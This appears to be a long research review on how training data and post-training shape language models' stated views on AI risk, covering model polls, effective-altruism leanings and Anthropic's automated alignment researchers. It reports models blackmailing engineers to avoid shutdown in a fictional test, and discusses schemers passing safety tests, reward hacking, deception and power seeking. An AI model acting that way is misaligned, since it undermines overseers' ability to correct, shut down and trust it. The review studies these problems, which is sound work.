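In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, using 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged whether the model's answers supported the subject, opposed it or took no side.

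Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Most of that change came in the first tenth of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses, the same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration and only one point more likely to give a neutral answer.

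Preference training usually changed models' views less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse responses in standard datasets often took nearly the same stance, so comparing them did little to shift the model's own. But one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more common. When the team built pairs of responses with clearly opposed stances, preference training could reshape the model's views, and the results varied by training method.

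Other traits seem to come mainly from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, as when someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other model's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

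The grouping was clear but not strong. On a scale from -1 to 1, where higher numbers mean tighter and better separated groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so pretraining text may not explain all of the difference between them. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

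The two studies are compatible if the result depends on what post-training covers. A conversation about immigration can directly show a model which stance to take, whereas few instruction datasets teach models to resist the framing effect. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) gives another reason to expect differences between subjects. It compared how well models' confidence matched their performance before and after supervised fine-tuning, across nine mixtures of training data. On common-sense questions, mixtures that did well before fine-tuning tended to do well afterwards, with correlations of 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was about -0.4 for both models, so mixtures that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterwards. The study measured confidence rather than opinions and covered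 only nine mixtures, but it seems unlikely that everything a model learns persists at the same rate.

### Do models drift back?

A change made in post-training might also be unstable. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretraining data. The pretraining corpus is much larger than the alignment dataset, so further training erases the effect of the alignment data first. They found that this tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

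*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two experiments by Ji and colleagues. In the first, training a model away from aligned behaviour produced lower errors than training it towards that behaviour, which suggests that models return to their earlier behaviour more easily than they leave it. In the second, models trained on more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when they were then trained on bad examples. If opinions about AI risk follow the same pattern, an assistant trained to give balanced answers could return to its old default after a company adapted it for another purpose. Ji and colleagues could not test this tendency to revert, which they call elasticity, across the whole of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

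Tice and colleagues tested for this effect by giving their finished models another 728 million tokens of training on Python code and multiple-choice questions, and did not find it. The models' rates of misaligned choices generally stayed where post-training had left them rather than returning to the base models' rates. The benefit of the added alignment text therefore also lasted through a long period of unrelated training.

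A smaller experiment had the opposite outcome. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training.

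The quantity of text may explain why the two results differ. The documents about animals contained about 5 million tokens, while even the short final run in the experiment by Tice and colleagues contained 500 million tokens of synthetic text. The models, training methods and tests also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, the effect of a small amount of text from one school late in training could fade, while the effect of the same ideas spread through a much larger body of text might last.

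Training a model back to an earlier behaviour does not erase everything it learned in between. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned and then trained back until their behaviour matched the starting point. These models still assigned higher probabilities to the text from their earlier fine-tuning than the original model did. A pull towards pretraining cannot by itself explain this difference. Two assistants could therefore give the same answer about AI risk but respond differently to the next round of training.

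### A case from a leading developer

Anthropic has reported a possible example in its own models. In a fictional scenario, Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Anthropic said it believed the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival. The company also said that its post-training at the time was making the behaviour neither worse nor better (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

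According to the statement, demonstrations of good behaviour were also not enough to solve the problem, and the most effective training taught Claude why the misaligned behaviour was wrong. If this is right, post-training can change a tendency from pretraining, but the tendency may persist until developers address it directly.

The account is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. Anthropic says it believes such text was the source, but the published statements do not describe a version of Claude trained without it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying the model "most likely learned" the behaviour through science fiction. If so, the behaviour would have come from the work of novelists and screenwriters rather than from any school of alignment research.

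### What this implies for questions about AI risk

Post-training probably influences a model's answers most on questions that its designers expect. Many people ask assistants whether AI will destroy humanity, so a developer has good reason to prepare examples of a careful answer. Far fewer ask whether an agent that cares only about its goal would accept correction, so the model's answer to that question may depend mostly on specialist writing in its pretraining data. A school of alignment thought could therefore have the most influence on technical questions that ordinary users rarely ask.

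A developer might train an assistant to mention several views of AI risk without specifying their order or how much space each one gets. The pretraining text could then determine which view comes first and which gets a single sentence at the end.

Post-training data can also be slanted. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, only more strongly, so it would have reinforced the existing pattern. Some post-training data consists of answers from earlier models. Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat made their models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. An older assistant's habit of beginning with one school's crux could pass to a newer model in the same way, even if the newer model's developer had balanced the pretraining corpus.

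## What do current models say about AI risk, and whose framing is it?

Language models from many companies give similar answers when asked how likely AI is to end humanity, and they usually name loss of control as the most likely cause. Loss of control is also the central concern of rationalist forum writing. But the questions and categories used have mostly come from that school or from safety research, so the answers may reflect the questions more than the models. No published study appears to have sorted models' open-ended answers about alignment by school of thought.

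### One question, 241 models

The largest test is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), by Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena. Kauk asked models about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, copying the question word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Thomas Dietterich and others criticised.

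On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked the question of general-purpose models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. His analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the true value, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The models had no system prompt or web access. Some models offered several reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Kauk asked each model five times at every setting it offered and averaged the five answers.

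| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The table slightly exaggerates how much the models agree, because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's figures on run-to-run variation imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

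More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released since. The upper ends of newer models' 90% ranges were also higher.

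Extra reasoning had almost no effect on the models' best guess, but it extended the range toward worse outcomes. Compared with the medium setting, the upper end of the range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting and 1.5 points lower with reasoning turned off.

The models agreed even more about the cause. On average, 88% of a model's answers named loss of control, which the prompt called "rogue AI". Another 10% named competition between companies or countries, 1% named failures within organisations, and almost none named malicious use.

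### Is 10% an echo?

An answer is an echo if a model gives it because its training text favoured it, and would keep giving it regardless of the evidence. Kauk thinks the 10% figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training.

The narrow spread fits this reading, but it is weak evidence by itself. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on tasks in navigation, medical triage and finance, and found that the models' risk attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's. Models can therefore cluster even without a famous poll to repeat. But *MillStone* (2025), a test of models' positions on controversial issues, found that nearly all the models agreed on 26 issues but differed by more than 80 percentage points on 12 others.

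The explanations offer more direct evidence. Kauk searched for words such as "survey", "poll", "experts" and "forecasters", and found at least one of them in 18% of the explanations. This search can both overcount and undercount references to surveys. It would include an explanation whose only match was "experts disagree", and it could miss one from a model that had learned the figure from a newspaper but supported it only with arguments.

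If models are repeating a figure from their training data, the survey is the obvious source, but it does not quite match their answers. A model that had memorised the survey's result for this exact question would answer 5%, and one that averaged the researchers' answers would say about 16%. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper by Katja Grace and colleagues that reports the survey, gives results for three wordings. Respondents asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%.

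Other published figures could push a model's answer towards 10%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates that run from 0% (the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with the heads of large AI companies at about 10% to 25%. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of human extinction this century at one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points of that. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. That report came too late to explain older models' answers. A model might also answer 10% simply because it is a round number that sounds serious but not certain.

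The results vary with the models' price, which rules out the simplest kind of echo, in which every model repeats the same figure. More capable models may understand the danger better. Kauk raises a related possibility, that models are beginning to know what they can do, and says his results are consistent with this but don't establish it.

But the results by release date are evidence against the idea that capability raises risk estimates. Kauk's analysis held price constant when it compared dates, and a model from late 2026 is usually far more capable than one from 2024 at the same price. If capability raised the estimates, newer models should have given clearly higher ones, and they did not. The data are compatible with anything from a small yearly fall in the odds to a rise of about 22% a year, whereas a tenfold increase in price was associated with 29% higher odds.

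Size might explain the pattern better. Large models usually cost more to run and can retain more rare text, so they may have learned more from specialists. Grace and colleagues note that survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates, and the same may be true of people who write about it. If so, expensive models' answers would still reflect their training text, but a different part of it. This is a guess, because Kauk did not measure the models' size or inspect their training data.

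### The school behind the question

The list of causes came from *An overview of catastrophic AI risks*, a 2023 safety paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Its description of rogue AI mentions agents far more intelligent than people, flawed objectives, power-seeking and deception, all familiar from forum writing and prosaic safety. The list had no "other" option and no way to reject the question. A model that shared the sceptics' view could answer 0%, but it would still have to pick a cause from the list.

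The question also favours loss of control as an answer. The outcome it describes includes permanent disempowerment, and people who have permanently lost power to AI have almost by definition lost control of it. Malicious use is a less natural answer, since a person who uses AI as a weapon normally wants to survive. The 88% therefore shows which of four causes from a safety paper the models choose for an outcome that nearly describes one of them. It doesn't show which problems with AI the models would raise if asked an open question.

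Apart from technical failures, only 40 of the 3,330 replies lacked a usable answer, so at most about 1% were refusals. But assistants are trained to follow instructions about format, so their compliance does not show that they would have chosen the question themselves.

Dietterich's complaint about the viewpoint of the original survey's questions also applies to Kauk's test. Scientific American reported that the group behind the survey had received part of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for AI. Grace replied that she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

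What AI researchers appear to worry about also depends heavily on the question and the choices offered. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 86% for false information such as deepfakes, 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools. These are mostly social harms and misuse, and Kauk's models almost never chose misuse. The two results don't conflict, because a harm can deserve great concern without being likely to end humanity.

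There is also no single human answer for the models to match. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly modified version of the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience chose to attend an event about AI risk, so it is no more representative of the public than the researchers are.

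### What chatbots say in their own words

Most of the evidence from open-ended answers comes from journalists and bloggers who asked a few chatbots a question. These anecdotes at least show which ideas appear when the chatbots aren't given a list of causes.

Neil Steinberg, a columnist at the *Chicago Sun-Times*, told Google's Gemini that people were worried it would kill everyone and asked how that would work. Steinberg used no specialist terms, but Gemini's reply, in Steinberg's *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, lists the paperclip maximiser first and loss of control and instrumental convergence second. Julian Cribb, who writes a newsletter on threats to humanity, asked ChatGPT how AI could make people extinct. The reply, printed in Cribb's *How AI thinks it might end humans* (2026), puts loss of control over a superintelligent AI first and biological threats second.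 In both replies, the central question by default was whether people could control a system whose goals conflict with theirs.

Misuse featured more prominently when Business Insider questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in September 2026. According to sofokleous10.gr's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), all four said that many experts consider human misuse a more immediate threat than AI itself, although Gemini still ranked loss of control as the most likely catastrophe. The prompt asked for scenarios that experts discuss, so the answers summarize expert opinion and might differ from what the models would say by default.

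The same four chatbots sounded more sceptical when a sceptic questioned them. *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone* describes asking them to evaluate a chain of events that leads to extinction. They agreed that the weakest step was the one in which superintelligent computers come to want a world without people. The sceptic wrote this summary, and asking a chatbot to look for weak steps makes it likely to find one. Still, someone who read only this exchange would think that the models agree with the sceptics.

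No known study has asked models the same question in the vocabularies of different schools. The company Opper has published two informal polls that come close. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asks models for their "p(doom)", a forum term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, which the poll defines as superintelligent AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 chose 26–50%, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 1–10%. Four of the five models' explanations use at least one of the terms "mesa-optimization", "deceptive alignment", "instrumental convergence" and "corrigible".

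Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* asks more plainly about the chance that AI ends humanity, and lets the models read each other's arguments. Five of the six models ended at 10%, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, which had both chosen 26–50% in the other poll. Only one of the six final explanations contains any of those four terms, and five mention expert surveys or expert consensus.

This looks like an effect of wording, but several things changed at once. The second question concerns extinction alone, which is less likely than extinction or disempowerment combined, and Claude gave that as a reason for its lower figure. The answer options also differed, so a model whose estimate was 5% would have had to choose between 3% and 10% in the debate. Still, the first poll is hard to reconcile with a fixed opinion. It describes roughly the same outcome as Kauk's question, yet three of its five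 answers are far above the range that covers 90% of his models.

Models use a different vocabulary when asked other questions. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) asked 75 models to describe how an AI would function at its best and sorted the ideas in their answers into themes. The largest theme, "Ethics and Responsibility", accounted for 36.2% of the 547 ideas and included fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and security. The paper compares this emphasis to long-standing criteria in the AI ethics literature. The theme combines fairness with safety, so it is too broad to identify a school. The question was also about ideal behaviour, not danger. Still, the answers show that models don't bring up the paperclip scenario every time they are asked about AI.

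Models' practical advice doesn't reflect alarm about AI either. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. Most of the recommendation lists included AI, and those that did usually ranked it first. When the researchers changed only a job's title to an AI-related one, the predicted salary rose by about 10%. Like many people in the industry, a model can apparently put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and still recommend a career in AI.

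### What the models say about giving and careers

The most systematic informal test of a community's influence concerns effective altruism. The movement overlaps with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports how ten configurations of seven models answered two questions on 9 May 2026: where they would give money if they had some, and what the morally best jobs are.

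The post's author scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 3 if it endorsed effective altruism by name, 2 if it endorsed the movement's way of reasoning without naming it, and 1 if it approvingly cited an associated framework or organisation, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell. On giving, two answers scored 3, three scored 2, two scored 1 and three scored 0. On careers, two scored 3, five scored 2 and three scored 1. Seven of the ten career answers ranked work on catastrophic AI risk as the best or second-best job, counting one tie for second place.

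| Models | Configurations | Average score, giving | Average score, careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini (Google) | 3 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Grok (xAI) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Claude and Gemini both average 1.8 across the two questions. The author argues that the tendency probably does not come from developers in the movement deliberately causing it, because it was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini. The test used one answer per configuration and one scorer, so it could only have detected a large difference.

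The choice of questions affected the results. The author first asked only for the morally best jobs, and models typically declined to commit. They gave concrete answers after he added that people disagree and told them to pick one. Five days after the test, he added a caveat that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than he had thought.

One reason for the caveat was an experiment with his mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities. She asked the free versions of three chatbots, in her own words, what they would do with money to give away. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. Most of the difference came from ChatGPT's free version, but her wording also mattered. Asking what the model would do with the money, instead of where it would donate, seemed to make the answers less typical of effective altruism.

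Readers reported other informal checks. One repeated the giving question through OpenRouter, where a user's saved preferences could not affect the answers, and got the same pattern. Another got similar answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. When users asked about religious giving in Jewish and Muslim terms, roughly one paragraph in six of the answers recommended the kind of charity that effective altruists favour, and the rest gave mostly traditional advice.

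One commenter on the forum offered an explanation that doesn't assume any special influence. Hardly anyone asks where to give money without a particular cause in mind, so effective altruists may have written much, perhaps most, of the good text that resembles such a question. When the commenter instead wrote Gemini a message from a parent who had just taken a son to hospital, felt privileged, and wanted to help other families, Gemini's answers contained nothing resembling effective altruism.

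In the mixture formula, the movement's conditional share is high for the abstract question and low for the parent's message. The author replied that his question had not demanded an impartial answer, and that a model could have said it would give to something connected with AI or to a cause its company cares about. That is a fair reading of the question, but people who ask it in writing may usually want an impartial answer, and models may have learned that pattern.

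None of this directly concerns alignment. A model could rank AI safety as the best career without taking any school's side on what the alignment problem is. The closest evidence comes from another commenter, who mentions in passing that Claude and Grok recommend bloggers close to the rationalist community and tend to favour functional decision theory over the theories that academic philosophers prefer. Functional decision theory comes from agent foundations and holds that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every system that runs the same reasoning. The commenter gives no prompts or counts, but the claim would be easy to check.

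### Five explanations and their predictions

Training text is only one possible source of a model's stated views. The explanations below can all be partly true, but they predict different results.

| What mainly drives the answer | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Volume of text | Adding or removing a school's text on the topic changes the answer, even if the question and post-training stay the same |
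| Wording of the question | The same model changes its framing when the question uses another school's terms |
| Post-training in general | A base model's answers are more varied than those of the assistant made from it |
| Developers' deliberate choices | Companies with different policies get different answers, and a change of policy produces a sudden shift |
| Merit of the view | The answer survives rewording and the removal of published polls from the training text, and changes when relevant evidence does |

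Prompt wording is the best-supported explanation, though most of the evidence comes from small tests. The mother's question, the parent's message and Opper's two polls suggest that a model's answer can change considerably with its prompt. Kauk used a single English prompt and lists that as a limitation. His narrow range shows that models give similar answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't show that any of them would still give 10% if the wording changed.

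The effect of volume is harder to test because someone has to change the training data. Tice and colleagues did so but tested models' choices of action, not their opinions about risk. The similarity between companies' models is indirect evidence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from different families expressed similar opinions, and suggests that overlapping internet data may be the reason. It also found that when models were asked to improve human-written posts, they changed the posts' stance in ways that the models' directly stated opinions did not fully predict. A school could therefore influence AI-edited writing in ways that asking models for their opinions would not reveal.

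Post-training affects how readily a model takes a position. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test of political stances, post-trained models gave neutral answers more often than their base versions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three pairs of base and post-trained models on an American opinion survey about economics. The base models were better at imitating individual respondents, while the post-trained models were generally better at directly estimating the distribution of answers.

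If AI risk follows the same pattern, a base model might reproduce much of the researchers' range from 0% to 70%, while its assistant version would give a moderate figure. Kauk selected models designed for chat, instructions or reasoning, so his results cannot show whether this happens. No study seems to have compared a base model's views on alignment with those of its assistant version.

There is little evidence so far that developers' deliberate choices affect models' views much. In Kauk's test, models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from American developers, but a joint test of all the regions was not statistically significant (P = 0.069). In the test on giving, Grok emphasized space exploration and the search for truth, which matches xAI's stated mission, so a company's priorities may sometimes show in its model's answers. Deliberate choices could also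 produce similar answers across companies, because companies may adopt similar policies or train their models on each other's output.

The view might also be common among models because it is well supported. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 survey by Field found that experts' disagreement about the risk depends partly on how familiar they are with the main ideas of AI safety. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who already find the arguments plausible may be more likely to study them. A model's view is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have learned the arguments and their proponents' confidence from the same texts.

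Kauk's results on reasoning do not settle whether the models reached 10% by weighing arguments or by repeating what they had read. More time to reason did not change their estimates on average, which might suggest repetition, but a well-supported estimate would also stay the same on reflection. A better test would give a model new evidence about something the estimate depends on, such as a convincing demonstration that a training method keeps systems willing to accept correction, and then ask for its estimate again. A model that kept giving 10% whichever way the evidence pointed would probably be repeating what it had read.

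## What would a tilt do to an AI doing alignment research, and could it be corrected?

In this section, a tilt is a model's tendency to favour one school's framing by default, whatever its cause. AI agents now do some alignment research with little human help, so a tilt could affect which research gets done, as well as what chatbots tell their users. No published study seems to have measured whether AI agents doing alignment research have a tilt. The available evidence comes from related tasks, such as choosing citations and reviewing papers, and from a large experiment with automated alignment researchers.

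### Where a tilt could enter research

A tilt could affect which problems AI agents choose to study. If a laboratory asked a hundred agents to propose projects on corrigibility and nearly all of them proposed a benchmark for chatbots that resist correction, few would study whether an agent with a fixed goal could have any reason to accept correction. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found some narrowing of this kind, although it did not sort ideas by school. It measured how much the ideas within a research area differ from one another. Agents' ideas averaged 0.554 on this measure, 7.5% below the 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. Ideas from different language models differed slightly more, at 0.570, but still less than human papers.

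Someone who read the proposals one at a time would not notice the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each look novel compared with existing papers but together follow a handful of templates.

An agent searching the literature could repeatedly overlook the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt showed a model 30 randomly chosen papers from this set and asked for a short article citing at most 10. The papers had their real titles and abstracts but invented authors and random dates, so the models could not favour famous names. Across eleven models from three companies, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6%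 for random choices. Depending on the model, 2 to 20 papers were never cited, although each appeared about 30 times.

Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable preference, but one of them completed 41 of the group's 53 prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. If the models' preference extends to alignment, an agent reviewing work on human oversight might skip the same ethics papers every time, even when it has been given them.

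A researcher must also decide which threat to look for. If a hospital's AI assistant gives some patients too low a priority, an agent that looks first for loss of control might test whether the assistant deceives the staff, while one that looks first for unfairness might check whether those patients are missing from the assistant's training records. Either could be right, and an agent that looked for the wrong threat could run careful experiments without finding the cause. Kauk's models usually named loss of control, but they were answering about human extinction or disempowerment, so their answers do not show which threat they would name in a hospital.

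A tilt could also affect how an agent judges research proposals. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to rank proposals, and one contains a proof about shutdown but no experiment. A model tilted toward benchmarks could rank it low every time. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated peer review and found that model reviewers kept giving low scores to certain types of human-written papers that human reviewers considered valuable, even after several revisions. The models also scored model-written papers above human-written ones on the same topic, a preference the human reviewers did not share.

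Signs of status influence models too. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) reports that models acting as reviewers systematically disadvantage papers from lower-ranked institutions. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises evidence that models' reference lists favour highly cited papers and prestigious venues. These biases could work against forum posts and independent researchers, so an agent might undervalue research from the forums even if it had learned their vocabulary.

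Finally, someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to call a problem solved. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, they are much less reassuring than ten independent results.

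An invented example shows how much a shared theory can weaken the combined evidence from ten papers. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a schemer passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is a schemer falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every test, the chance after ten passes is about 9%. The overall conclusion can therefore be badly overconfident even if none of the papers contains a mistake of its own.

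### Why many copies would share one tilt

Copies of one model with the same instructions draw their answers from the same probability distribution, so their answers differ only by chance. If the model proposes experimental work 70% of the time, about 700 of 1,000 copies will propose it. The other 300 aren't committed to an alternative, because repeating the request would probably produce a different 300. In a human field, by contrast, a minority can spend years developing its own approach.

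Adding copies therefore does not correct a shared mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 30% of good proposals. A majority vote of nine independent reviewers would reject about 10% of them, but nine copies that shared all their mistakes would still reject 30%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but produce worse results overall than noisier, independent judgements.

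Using models from several companies would only partly correct a tilt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar designs as possible causes. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. But Alemohammad and colleagues found that models from different companies also agreed on citations almost as closely as models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration in citations.

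Agents do not always repeat one approach, though. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined agents that carry out whole empirical studies, and its subtitle describes them as "methodologically diverse" but "interpretively vulnerable". If that is also true in alignment research, a tilt might matter more when agents interpret results than when they choose methods.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

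*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic study, is the closest look at AI agents doing alignment research. It tested whether agents could find training methods that make small language models behave better, using ten well-known failures that public benchmarks already measure.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard and forum that all five agents could read.

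The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall, so agents could not succeed by improving only the easy ones. The team also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

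The table gives the best result for each failure, as Chen and colleagues reported it in the study's original version.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately treats as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
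| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
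| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations where another model tried to provoke the failure, the trained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues then recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. These researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

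The agents had an advantage because they tried roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, while the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to overstate how good that method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison, but as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine.

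### What the agents chose to try

The agents' choices are rare evidence of how existing literature can shape automated research. For most failures, one training method dominated the agents' proposals. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. They do not separate what the agents learned in training from what the agents read in the survey, so the result does not show that the training corpus was responsible.

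The agents converged even when they started from different ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer account of the study, describes a test on jailbreaks in which some teams of five agents received five different human ideas and others received one shared idea or none. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured their variety in bits, where 0 means that all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means that the agents use all eight equally. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and later all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits. None of the three did clearly better than the others.

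On jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, the agents began mostly with supervised fine-tuning but switched to preference training once it scored better. This suggests that a tilt from the literature need not last when agents get quick and reliable feedback, but much of alignment research has no such feedback.

### Work that a program can score

All ten tasks are mainly prosaic safety, in the sense that researchers change a real model and measure the result. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because benchmarks can measure success, and they warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is harder to check. The study's original title included the claim that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures", while the later title refers only to "well-characterized" ones.

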